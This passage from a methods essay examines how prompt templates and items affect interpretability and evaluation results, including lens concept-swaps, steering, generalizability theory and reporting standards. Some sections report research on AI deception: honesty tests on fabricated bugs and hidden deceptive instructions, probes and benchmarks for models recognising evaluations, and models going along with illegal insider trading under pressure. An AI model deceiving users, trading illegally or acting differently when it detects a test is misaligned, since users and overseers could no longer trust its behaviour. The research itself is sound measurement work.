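| Swap only the rest of the concept | 90 | 28% | 20% to 38% |
| Swap one concept in 16 kinds of question | 192 | 40% | 33% to 47% |

The gap between 61% and 28% is large enough to be convincing on prompts of this kind. It supports the paper's claim that the part of a representation captured by the lens matters most for reasoning, although that part typically accounts for only 10% to 15% of the variance. The difference between Haiku and the two larger models is much less certain. It is 16 points, with an interval of ±19 points if the samples are treated as independent. A paired bootstrap over the 50 prompts would probably narrow that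 interval.

The last interval in the table is too narrow because the 192 swaps aren't independent. They come from four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four concepts and four questions in each. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. If the correlation between swaps from the same category were only 0.1, Qiu's formula would still widen the margin from 7 points to about 16. The 40% success rate also depends on which categories were tested. Replacing number words with a category where swaps work as well as they do for countries would raise the rate without any change in the model.

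Gurnee and colleagues partly explain this variation. A swap tends to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the intervention. Readers can use this to predict which other prompts a swap will work on, which they can't do from an overall success rate.

Some of their claims are about differences between prompts. They showed the model eight passages in various languages and replaced the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another, for example Spanish with French. When they asked the model to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in it, its answers matched the new language on nearly every trial. When they asked it to continue the passage, it continued in the original language. Because every passage appeared with every type of question, differences between passages can't explain the contrast. Eight passages are enough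 to show a difference this large, but too few to estimate how often it would occur in other texts.

The wording of instructions also affected the results. In an experiment like Lindsey's with the word "aquariums", Gurnee and colleagues averaged their results over several phrasings. Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept appear in the lens less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than saying nothing about it. "Don't think about X" suppressed the concept less than the "ignore" phrasings. Merely mentioning the concept sometimes had almost as much effect as an instruction to focus on it. An experiment with only one phrasing of each instruction could therefore have found a larger or smaller gap between the "think about" and "ignore" instructions.

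The same kind of intervention also had different effects on two sets of honesty tests. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles whenever someone interrupted it to ask. This also made it more honest when nobody interrupted. They then removed the directions for words related to ethics and reflection, to test whether the improvement depended on them. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with lower being more honest:

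| Test | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cases of fabricated software bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 100 role-plays with a hidden deceptive instruction | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the words cancelled 83% of the improvement. On the second, the trained model lost 0.18 of its 0.33 improvement, or 55%, but the original model also got worse by 0.10. If we subtract that 0.10, the loss specific to the training is only 0.08, about a quarter of the improvement. The list of removed words also differed, with 176 words for the first test and 63 for the second, so the prompts may not be the only reason why the results differ.

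### Attempts to repeat the lens results

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda to review the paper before it came out. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he reports an attempt to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with two junior researchers. They built the lens from 25 prompts and wrote new test sets:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Working across languages | Replicated |
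| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Changing which item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Facts that need an unspoken intermediate step | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic with several steps | Failed |

Nanda accepts the paper's main claim, that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read. He thinks the failures may come from mistakes in the replication or from the weaker model.

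Nanda's result on facts shows how the choice of prompts can matter. In the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that swapping France for another country also swaps part of the answer. A successful swap would then not show that the model first worked out the country. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this on their own prompts and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model computes the concept first. Nanda suspects that his own set contained too many pairs like France and Paris, because Qwen couldn't answer harder questions without writing out its reasoning.

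As in the earlier patching example, the two studies had to use somewhat different questions because the models know different facts. Testing Claude on the questions Qwen can answer would help separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the model.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens captures a median of 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's direction. Another researcher built a lens for Llama-3.3-70B and got 6.1%, which was stable across 128 prompts. But Gurnee and colleagues approximated each concept with 16 of the lens's token directions, while the Llama analysis used the 200 strongest directions of J. With 1,076 directions, the Llama figure would have been 50%. The stability across prompts shows that sampling error is small for a given number of directions, but the match with the paper depends on choosing 200.

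The same researcher then injected the part of each concept inside the lens's space and the part outside it, and asked Llama what it detected. With six concepts, the inside part made the model more likely to say yes than the outside part did, as expected. With 16 concepts, the difference reversed. Because random directions also raised the probability of a yes, the researcher instead counted how often the model named the concept. After trying several cutoffs between inside and outside, the researcher chose 2,000 directions. At that cutoff, Llama named the concept for 80% of the inside parts and none of the outside parts.

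It was reasonable to drop a measure that failed a content-free control. But choosing the cutoff that gives the clearest contrast and then reporting that contrast inflates the result, and testing on new concepts could show by how much. A follow-up at the chosen cutoff combined the inside part of one concept with the outside part of another. The model named a concept in three of 12 trials, and each time it was the inside one. If the model were equally likely to name either, there would be a one in eight chance that all three were the inside one.

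A third attempt, on GPT-2 small and medium, compared the J-lens with an older method called the logit lens, which skips the correction J and applies the model's last step directly. On 60 new prompts, the logit lens predicted the model's next token better than the J-lens in all 11 layers tested in the small model and in 22 of 23 in the medium model. Building the J-lens from 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

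This result counts against using the J-lens on GPT-2, but it is little evidence about the success rates for Claude, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and the researcher didn't swap any concepts. The J-lens is meant to show concepts that a model may mention later, so the next token is a poor test of it, but it also did worse than the logit lens on tokens further ahead. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence when building the J-lens improved the average rank it gave the correct token in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, although the logit lens remained far better.

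### Steering and room for improvement

Tan and colleagues reported similar variation earlier, in a 2024 study of steering. The effect of a steering direction varied widely between inputs from the same dataset, and on some inputs it had the opposite of the intended effect. For several concepts, steering also failed under reasonable changes to the prompt. Some of the variation came from biases unrelated to the concept, such as a preference for a particular answer letter. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence that such variation can occur than of how common it is today.

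Part of the variation between templates has a simple cause. If a model already succeeds on most prompts, steering has little left to improve. Suppose that steering corrects exactly half of a model's failures under each of four templates:

| Template | Success without steering | Success with steering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
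| 4 | 94% | 97% | 3 points |

The gain in success rate varies more than tenfold across templates, but dividing it by the failure rate without steering gives 50% for every template, which means steering corrects half of the failures. This ratio is unreliable when there are few failures. With 100 prompts, template 4 has only six, and correcting three of them gives a 95% Wilson interval of 19% to 81%.

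A large gain can also be a sign of a poor template. In the example, the model scores far higher with template 4 and no steering than with template 1 and steering, so a user would do better to change the prompt. The score under template 1 might even be low because correct answers are in the wrong format. Steering could then gain 35 points by making the model follow the format, without affecting the ability the researcher meant to study. Readers can notice such cases if the score without steering is published for each template.

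The baseline needs particular care with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies of them. The rewritten version never matches the original activations exactly. If researchers edit one direction and then run the model on the rewritten activations, the measured effect combines the edit with the damage from the imperfect match. To avoid this, they can add only the edit to the original activations:

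h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h stands for the original activations, z for the strengths of the learned directions, z′ for the strengths after the edit, and D for the matrix that turns strengths back into activations. Without this precaution, a template that the autoencoder fits badly could seem to respond strongly to steering even though much of the change comes from the poor fit.

Lamsiyah and colleagues count a few selected examples of changed behaviour as weak evidence that a feature can control a task. For stronger evidence, they ask for comparisons with other methods under matched conditions and tests of robustness and side effects. In one of the survey's comparisons, which tested steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into a chosen language, an ordinary difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the version built from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The conditions weren't matched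 because the two methods used different layers, so the 42-point gap can't be attributed to the autoencoder alone.

### Which words in the prompt mattered?

Some interventions change the text instead of the activations. Researchers use them to test attribution methods, which rank the words of a prompt by how much they influenced the output. One method ranks words by their attention weights, and another by the gradient of the output.

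Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared these two methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, using 500 examples from each. For every example, they kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest, removed the others, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method beat, so 50% is chance. They computed 95% bootstrap intervals from 200 resamples, which is low even for a rough interval.

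In 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, the chosen tokens did worse than random tokens. Without this comparison, their scores could still have looked good, because a few random words may also preserve much of a prediction.

Which method did better could depend on the dataset. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
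| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 53.2% | 46.0% | +7.2 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 52.5% | 47.4% | +5.1 |
| AG News (news topics) | 47.5% | 42.2% | +5.3 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.2% | 97.2% | −12.0 |

A study using only film reviews would have recommended attention for this model, and one using only e-SNLI would have recommended the gradient.

The text around the chosen words also affected the results. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test but replaced the other tokens with words from other examples instead of deleting them. On e-SNLI, the attention method's win rate for a Llama-3.2 model fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient method's barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. The chosen words were the same in both tests, but attention went from 2.7 points ahead of the gradient method when the model was given those words alone to 40.8 points behind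 when they were placed among unrelated words.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether a difference between languages came from the texts. On reviews originally written in each language, the win rate for GPT-2 was 52.4% in German and 15.8% in French. When they translated the same 200 English sentences into both languages, the rates were 34.1% in German and 37.6% in French. Most of the 37-point gap therefore seems to have come from the choice of reviews.

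## How many templates and items does a claim need?

Researchers can run only a limited number of prompts, which they have to divide between templates and items. The best division depends on whether the differences between models vary more across templates or across items. Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement, provides a way to calculate it.

### Generalizability theory

Suppose a school wants to compare students by their essays. A student's mark depends on the student's ability, the essay topic and who marks the essay. In 1972, Lee Cronbach and colleagues published a method for separating these influences, and Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* followed in 2001. In this method, whatever the researcher wants to compare, here the students, is called the object of measurement. The conditions that could have been different, here the topics and the markers,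 are called facets. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method to essays marked by people and by language models, and treats both facets as random effects.

The analysis starts with a G study, in which researchers collect scores under many combinations of conditions and estimate how much variance comes from each source. They then use those variances in a D study to predict how reliable another design would be, for example one with three markers instead of two.

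In an interpretability experiment, the models take the place of the students, and templates and items are the facets. For k templates and n items, with every item in every template, the generalizability coefficient is

coefficient = V(model) / [V(model) + V(template × model)/k + V(item × model)/n + V(residual)/(k × n)],

where V stands for variance. The coefficient is the share of variance in the models' average scores that reflects real differences between the models. By convention, researchers often aim for 0.80. The template and item effects from the earlier additive model don't appear in the formula, because they cancel in a ranking.

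Suppose the four variances are 1, 4, 0.3 and 2, in the order of the formula. One template with one item gives 1 / (1 + 4 + 0.3 + 2) = 0.14. The table shows other designs. Its last column is the chance of ranking two randomly chosen models correctly, if all the effects are normally distributed.

| Templates | Items | Prompts per model | Coefficient | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
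| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 62% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.81 | 85% |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 | 88% |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.75 | 83% |

With one template, the template-by-model variance stays at 4 even with a thousand items, so the coefficient can't rise above 0.20. Twenty templates with ten items each reach 0.81 with a fifth as many prompts. Using only one item is also a mistake, because that item may happen to suit one of the models. If every prompt takes the same work, the best ratio of templates to items is roughly the ratio of their interactions with the model, here 4 / 0.3, or about 13 to 1. In practice, a good new template usually takes more work than a new item, so it makes sense to use fewer templates and more items than this ratio suggests.

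### How many framings do the evaluation-awareness probes need?

Noël applied the formula to the probes for evaluation awareness in four Qwen2.5 models. With one pair of framings and one sample of items, which is current practice, the coefficient is 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings with the existing items would raise it to 0.541.

With these variances, a researcher therefore cannot reach 0.80 by adding framings without also adding items. The ceiling of 0.021 implies that the template-by-model variance is about 47 times the variance between the models. The published coefficients imply that even with ten times as many scoring prompts, a researcher would need nearly 300 pairs of framings to reach 0.80. This is mainly because these four models hardly differ once their scores are averaged over many framings.

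Other assumptions give much smaller numbers:

| Assumption | Framings needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|
| The Qwen2.5 models differ as little as Noël measured | No number is enough with the existing items |
| They differ as much as their published scores suggest | About 9 |
| The models are from the OLMo-2 family, with the variances measured there | 10 |
| Evaluation and deployment framings are separate facets | 56 evaluation framings |

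The figure of 9 is optimistic, because the published scores came from a single contrast set and part of their spread may be due to its wording. The figure of 10 doesn't have this problem, since the OLMo-2 models did differ measurably across framings. The figure of 56 accounts for the fact that Noël's 36 pairs share only 12 framings. Analysing the pairs as unrelated gives the full design a coefficient of 0.629, while treating the two kinds of framing as separate facets gives 0.257.

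Four models are too few to choose between these numbers. A variance estimated from four observations has a 95% interval from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it, even if the observations are independent and normally distributed. The coefficient also depends on the models as well as the prompts, and it will be higher if the group includes models that are obviously different. For comparisons across model families with one pair of framings, Noël got a coefficient of 0.00002 from seven models in three families, and 0.640 after adding three models from a fourth family. Noël rejects the higher figure because all three added models had under 2 billion parameters, so the new family differed from the others in size as well as in origin.

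One framing seems far too few to rank similar models with this probe, and even ten may be too few. Adding framings also wouldn't correct the difference in format within the scoring set.

### Rankings and levels

A researcher who wants to claim that a model scores 60%, not just that it outscores another model, also has to account for some templates being harder than others. The coefficient for absolute levels, called the index of dependability, therefore adds the template variance (divided by k), the item variance (divided by n) and the template-by-item variance (divided by kn) to the denominator. If these variances are 3, 2 and 1 in the example, the coefficient falls from 0.81 to 0.63 with 20 templates and ten items, and from 0.20 to 0.12 with one template and a thousand items. In Noël's data, the two coefficients differed little for Qwen2.5 (0.018 against 0.014) but more for OLMo-2 (0.263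 against 0.131).

Both coefficients are estimates, so they need intervals. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which treats three prompting strategies as a sample of those in common use, computes both from a Bayesian model. It draws many plausible sets of variances from the model and calculates the coefficients for each set, which gives a range for each coefficient.

For the rate of one model, a margin of error is easier to plan with than a coefficient. If there are enough items that chance in the items hardly matters, then

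number of templates ≈ (1.96 × standard deviation between templates / desired margin)².

In the earlier population, where half the templates succeed on 90% of prompts and half on 20%, the standard deviation is 35 points, so a margin of 10 points requires about 47 templates. To compare two particular models, the researcher uses the standard deviation of their difference. This was 36.5 points for models A and B in the earlier example, so the same margin would require about 51 templates. If the standard deviation were only 10 points, four or five templates would seem sufficient, but an estimate of the standard deviation from so few would be very uncertain.

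### Where templates come from

The formulas assume that the templates are a random sample from a stated target population. When no list of suitable wordings exists, researchers have to approximate such a sample.

When users already make the kind of request being studied, their own prompts are the best source of templates. A researcher can sample some at random, keep the wording, and insert the experiment's items. Researchers outside AI companies can do this with public collections of chatbot conversations, but the people who chose to share their conversations may not be typical users.

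When users rarely make a request, several people can independently write templates for it from the same short brief, before anyone has seen results. Because one person's templates tend to resemble each other, the researcher should record who wrote each one and treat each writer's templates as a cluster. Ten templates from each of three writers may contain little more information than one template from each.

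A language model can paraphrase one template into many, but someone has to check that the meaning survived. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions and checked them by hand. They accepted 90% for a set of simple language tasks and 84% for a harder set. Two people checked 375 of the paraphrases, and their agreement was good on the simple tasks (Cohen's kappa of 0.77) but only moderate on the hard ones (0.49), so the check involves judgement. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that others can skip this check. That may be fine for a median over 200 paraphrases, but it is riskier with five, because if 16% of paraphrases are wrong, there is a better than even chance that the five include at least one wrong paraphrase.

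One faulty template can account for most of the variance in an analysis. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing excluded the template because his rules require all variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. The exclusion makes sense for a claim about what a model knows, but the template belongs in the sample for a claim about how often ordinary users get a usable answer, since users often forget such instructions.

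Paraphrases also stay close to the original wording. If a question presupposes that the model can introspect, two hundred paraphrases of it probably will too.

### Multi-prompt evaluation

Benchmark designers usually gave each task a single instruction, and Mizrahi and colleagues wrote their paraphrases to test this practice. They ran up to 16 open models on 25 tasks, with around 200 paraphrases per task. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in one instruction lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger Flan-T5 model's by 46%.

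On the ten simple language tasks, the rankings of the models agreed only weakly across paraphrases, with Kendall's W between 0.27 and 0.54. On the 15 harder tasks, W was between 0.63 and 0.87. For 15 of the 25 tasks, there were two paraphrases whose rankings mostly disagreed with each other. Chance alone would produce some odd rankings, though, because each paraphrase was tested on only 100 examples and 200 paraphrases give 19,900 pairs to search. W is the better guide because it uses all the paraphrases.

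The recommended summary of scores across templates depends on the purpose. The average measures how well a model performs across varied wordings, while the score on the best template suits a developer who will use only one prompt. The two summaries can rank models differently, so a paper that uses several templates still has to state which summary it reports.

The models in that study are now several generations old, and later work has mostly been about how many templates are enough. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) used 12 per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its measures of variance and ranking consistency were about the same with 12 templates as with over 100. Twelve templates may therefore be enough to estimate how much wording matters on a test like this, but not necessarily enough to rank models with similar scores.

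### Two hundred versions of one safety prompt

A more recent experiment applied the idea to safety testing. The researchers took a published prompt that pressures a model to trade on inside information, and generated 200 versions with the same meaning. Fifty were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran each version 100 times on each model and recorded how often the model went along with the illegal trade.

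Claude Sonnet 4 refused on every run of every version. Llama 3.3 made the trade in more than 85% of runs on the published prompt but in about 1% on shorter ones. Qwen 3 made it in 0% of runs on the much shorter versions and about 30% on the slightly shorter ones. Llama 2's rate rose with prompt length and then stayed high, and its rate on the published prompt was similar to its rate on others of about the same length. Someone who tested Llama 3.3 with only one prompt would have called it dangerous or safe depending on whether they used the published wording or a brief version.

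The researchers suspect that the published prompt entered the newer models' training data and made them misbehave on it. The experiment can't show this, because they also report raised rates of misbehavior on paraphrases of about the same length, which an effect of length could explain equally well. The much shorter versions may also have lost some of the details that create the pressure, so they may not have been equivalent.

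This design has many templates and one item, so the results can support a claim about wordings of this scenario, but not about insider trading in general, let alone harmful requests. It also used more runs per version than necessary to estimate the averages. Suppose the versions' true rates average 50% and have a standard deviation of 30 points. The average of 50 versions then has a standard error of 4.3 points with 100 runs each and 4.6 points with ten, so using ten would have freed 90% of the runs for other scenarios with little loss of precision.

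A five-day student project had the same imbalance. It tested 14 models on three alignment evaluations, using 26 wording variations but only seven base prompts. The results were mostly too inconsistent to interpret, except that models tended to flatter the user more when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical.

### Choosing the best question for each model

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measure evaluation awareness from a model's outputs alone. They show the model a transcript, ask whether the transcript came from an evaluation or from real use, and compute an AUROC from the answers. They wrote or collected 20 wordings of the question, including one about whether the interaction served a practical task or measured the model's performance.

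For each model, the benchmark tries every set of up to five of the 20 questions on a fifth of the transcripts, keeps the set with the highest AUROC, and averages the answers to those questions. On 746 transcripts, the 12 models had AUROCs from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). A fixed set of questions from an earlier study, chosen to suit GPT-4.1, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08 for other models, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12. On held-out transcripts, the gains from adding questions levelled off at five to seven.

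Similar questions could get opposite answers. GPT-5.4 classified 0% to 5% of transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked about their origin.

Picking the best questions is a reasonable way to measure how well a model can recognise a test when the wording suits it. It doesn't show how well the model does on a typical question, where the ranking of models could differ. The best set is chosen from 21,699 possible sets of up to five questions, so its AUROC on the transcripts used to choose it will be too high. Li and colleagues checked the method on held-out transcripts for four models, but they report the main scores on the full collection, which probably inflates them a little.

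They also ran an experiment in which six models judged real-use transcripts written by the same six models, and found that 11.25% of the variance in the judges' scores came from which model had written the transcript. This facet has nothing to do with the question, so adding twenty more questions would not have reduced that variance.

### What the same budget can buy

Testing 20 templates on every item costs 20 times as much as testing one, and researchers may object that they can't afford it. But they don't have to run every combination. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, run a small share of the combinations, spread evenly over templates and items, and predict the rest. In the simplest version of their model,

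log-odds of a correct answer = quality of the template − difficulty of the item.

If a template does well on a few hard items, it would probably do well on easier ones too. A simple model based on this idea accurately estimated how performance on MMLU varied over 100 templates, with as many evaluations as running two templates in full. The model would do badly where templates engage different mechanisms, because it leaves out the possibility that a template suits particular items. Its estimates also cover only the 100 templates in the pool, so the researcher still has to argue that these represent others.

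Compute seldom seriously limits how many templates and items a probe study can use. Noël built and scored 36 directions in each of ten small models in about six hours on a consumer graphics card. Circuit searches and experiments on the largest models need much more compute, so the division of prompts between templates and items matters more in those studies.

Messing compared three ways of spending the same number of model calls on MMLU. The first asked each question three times with one template, the second asked as many different questions as possible with one template, and the third allocated calls based on a small pilot study. Because differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, the pilot-based design added new questions first, and other templates only after using all 200 questions in the pool. Repeating questions gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those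 of the pilot-based design. At large budgets, the pilot-based design also had half the error of the second design, which had run out of new questions and could not improve further.

With a larger pool of questions, that second advantage would have come much later. The result supports running a pilot, but it also shows that templates don't always matter most. MMLU has fixed answers and a familiar format, so the wording can have little effect. Messing found that on a safety benchmark graded by other language models, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of grader contributed 43.8%. An interpretability experiment that uses a model as grader, as Lindsey's did, may benefit more from a second grader than from a tenth template.

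Qiu tested whether a pilot study can predict such trade-offs. With data from 15 questions, Qiu predicted that drawing 100 maths problems from ten templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation of the score by 3.49. The measured figure on other questions was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 splits of the data, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%. For programming tasks, the results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict that 40 tasks from two projects would be about as informative as 26 tasks drawn at random.

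For the any-of-16-attempts score, where Qiu's widened intervals also fell short, the estimated correlation between problems from the same template ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which 15 questions were in the pilot. An estimate near zero from so small a pilot doesn't justify using only one template.

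## What should a paper report, and how should a reanalysis be done?

Readers can judge a study's headline rate only if they know which prompts produced it, whether the study used one template or fifty. Researchers already have most of this information when an experiment ends, so publishing it takes little extra work.

| What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The claim and its target population of prompts and models | Check whether the tested prompts resemble that population |
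| The numbers of items, templates and models | See how much independent evidence there is of each kind |
| Who chose the prompts, how, and which ones they dropped | Tell whether a filter changed the population or inflated the rate |
| The resampling unit, number of resamples and interval type | Know which sources of variation the interval covers |
| The result for every template | See whether a few templates produce the effect or reverse it |
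| The same statistic for a content-free control | Judge how high a meaningless direction or a random circuit would score |
| The prompts themselves and the score on each one | Recompute the interval with a different unit or statistic |

Conference rules already cover part of this. The author checklist at the end of Trott's paper has items on which factors of variability the error bars capture, how the authors calculated them, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or standard error. But an author could comply by writing "95% bootstrap interval over 400 prompts" even if all 400 came from one template.

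*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which tests whether interpretability methods can correct a model's errors in medical triage, comes closer to reporting the full list. It gives Wilson intervals for proportions and, for a correlation measure, a BCa bootstrap with 1,000 resamples and a fixed random seed. The vignettes that physicians wrote for it, the code and the model's outputs are public. Its statistics section doesn't name the resampling unit, which would matter if several vignettes shared a scenario.

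Noël would add the pipeline choices that changed the evaluation-awareness scores, such as which layers and tokens count.

### One result, reported twice

All numbers in this example are invented. A paper might contain this sentence:

> A refusal direction makes language models refuse 78% of harmful requests (n = 400, 95% interval 74% to 82%).

The same data, reported in full, could read:

> Adding the direction made Model X refuse 78% of 400 harmful requests (95% interval 57% to 99%). Random directions of the same length, averaged over 20 draws, made it refuse 30%. The difference is 48 percentage points (30 to 66). Eight people each wrote one template before anyone ran the model, and each template contains 50 different requests. The 400 requests exclude another 100 that Model X refused without steering. Both intervals are t intervals over the eight templates. The claim covers only Model X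 and English requests that it would otherwise answer, in wordings like these.

| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 96% | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 52% | 28% |
| Random directions | 34% | 30% | 36% | 28% | 32% | 30% | 26% | 24% |

The interval for the refusal rate is now five times as wide because the sample is the templates rather than the prompts. Judging by the control, a meaningless direction would have produced nearly two fifths of the 78%. The table also shows that the direction under study has almost no effect in template 8. If, for instance, that template places the request inside a story, this result would matter more than the average to a developer who wants to prevent harmful fiction.

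The claim that a refusal direction exists is as strong as before, since that direction beats random directions by at least 26 points in seven of the eight templates. The fuller version only leaves out the suggestion that the 78% figure applies to language models in general.

### How often wording exceeds the method

In a pilot audit, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of claims from 50 interpretability papers were worded more strongly than their methods supported (95% interval about 44% to 63%). They ranked methods and wording on three levels, from association to intervention to counterfactual, and counted a claim if its wording was on a higher level than its method. For example, they would count "the model encodes X" if it were based only on a probe, because a probe is on the lowest level and that wording is on the highest.

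Of the 185 scorable claims, 76 exceeded their method by one rung and 23 by two. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain this, because the rate of overclaiming was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere.

Joshi and colleagues computed the interval by resampling whole papers. This treats the papers as a random sample, although they chose the papers to span the main methods. The interval covers the choice of papers but not the choice of rater. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims from one fixed prompt. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the claims, below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

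Depending on the rater, 34% to 66% of claims exceeded their method, a wider range than the published interval. Opus 4.5's rate fell from 53.5% in the main annotation to 41.9% with the fixed prompt, so the audit's headline rate depended on the prompt. The seven raters average 51%, so "about half" is a fair summary, but the decimal place in 53.5% isn't meaningful.

The audit also treats the word "encodes" inconsistently. Its coding rules put the word on the top rung, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy, because they measured wording and not whether the findings are correct.

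Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked specifically for a section stating the assumptions under which an experiment would identify a cause, and found none in ten papers. They also report none in a further 30, but the two people who coded those saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to include such a section. The two coders' agreement on what type of claim an abstract makes had an alpha of 0.57, almost the same as that of the language models in the other audit. The two tasks differ, but the similar scores suggest that claims are hard to classify for both people and language models.

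The last two questions on the checklist from Joshi and colleagues apply directly to prompts: what did the authors vary to test robustness (prompt templates are the first example), and where does the claim stop applying?

### Is a Jaccard index of 0.8 enough?

As a minimum standard, Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers repeat a circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap resamples of their prompts, and call the circuit stable if the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits is above 0.8. They propose this because a single search returns one circuit with no indication of how easily other data would have changed it.

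They call the number "a tentative suggestion" and want the field to discuss it. They think a circuit that falls short can still be published, but with a caveat. They also note that the index counts all edges equally, so changes among unimportant edges could hide the fact that the important ones are stable. They tested only one family of search methods, on three simple tasks.

Méloux and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and task with redrawn prompts. Only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes the stability threshold, and its circuit is an uninformative single edge. A stability threshold therefore needs to be paired with a measure of faithfulness, and they do recommend reporting how much the circuit's error varies across resamples.

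The threshold is also stricter for small circuits. If two circuits of k edges share all but one edge, their index is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 0.50 for three edges, 0.75 for seven and 0.90 for 20. Two circuits of 1,000 edges could share all but 100 and still reach 0.82. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 33 edges, so one borderline edge could determine whether some of them passed.

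An average index can hide a split between two different circuits. Suppose 90% of resamples give circuit A and the other 10% give circuit B, which shares no edges with A. Two resamples then agree completely with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and otherwise share no edges, so the average index is 0.82. The circuit counts as stable even though one resample in ten gives an entirely different one. Méloux and colleagues saw indices fall into separate clusters in some of their GPT-2 small results, though they note that a few borderline edges could also cause this.

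The index also depends on the number of prompts, so a circuit that fails with 100 prompts may pass with 10,000 of the same kind. Even if it passes, the circuit may not hold on a template missing from the data.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing more than the average. They can report the share of resamples that contain each edge, which would show a split between A and B, and the index between circuits from different templates, which would show whether the circuit depends on wording. They can also report an index for random circuits of the same size as the content-free control.

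### How to redo someone else's experiment

Someone who suspects that a result depends on its prompts can test this in five steps:

1. **Reproduce the original number on the original prompts.** Otherwise, a different result on new prompts could come from a difference in the code. Noël reproduced three of Manek's four scores for the Qwen2.5 models to within 0.002, but only after matching three conventions that the paper doesn't state.
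2. **Fix the alternative prompts before running any of them.** This includes writing down what a new wording must share with the original, who will write it, and how small an effect would have to be before it no longer matters.
3. **Change only the prompts.** The model, grading and exclusion rules stay the same. Noël's code checks that the task text is identical, byte for byte, in every framing. If the original researchers picked the best layer, the critic has to decide whether to keep that layer, which tests the published direction, or to repeat the choice on the new prompts, which tests the method.
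4. **Report every variant, including the original.** Noël lists the correlation with model size for all 36 pairs of framings, so readers can see where the three highlighted pairs fall.
5. **Distinguish between an absent effect and a design that can't detect it.** A result that isn't significant could mean either.

The last step requires an interval. Suppose that the original paper reported a gain of 48 points, and that a gain below 10 points would be too small to matter:

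| Gain on the new templates | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 30 ± 12 points | The effect is real but smaller than published |
| 5 ± 4 points | The effect is absent or too small to matter |
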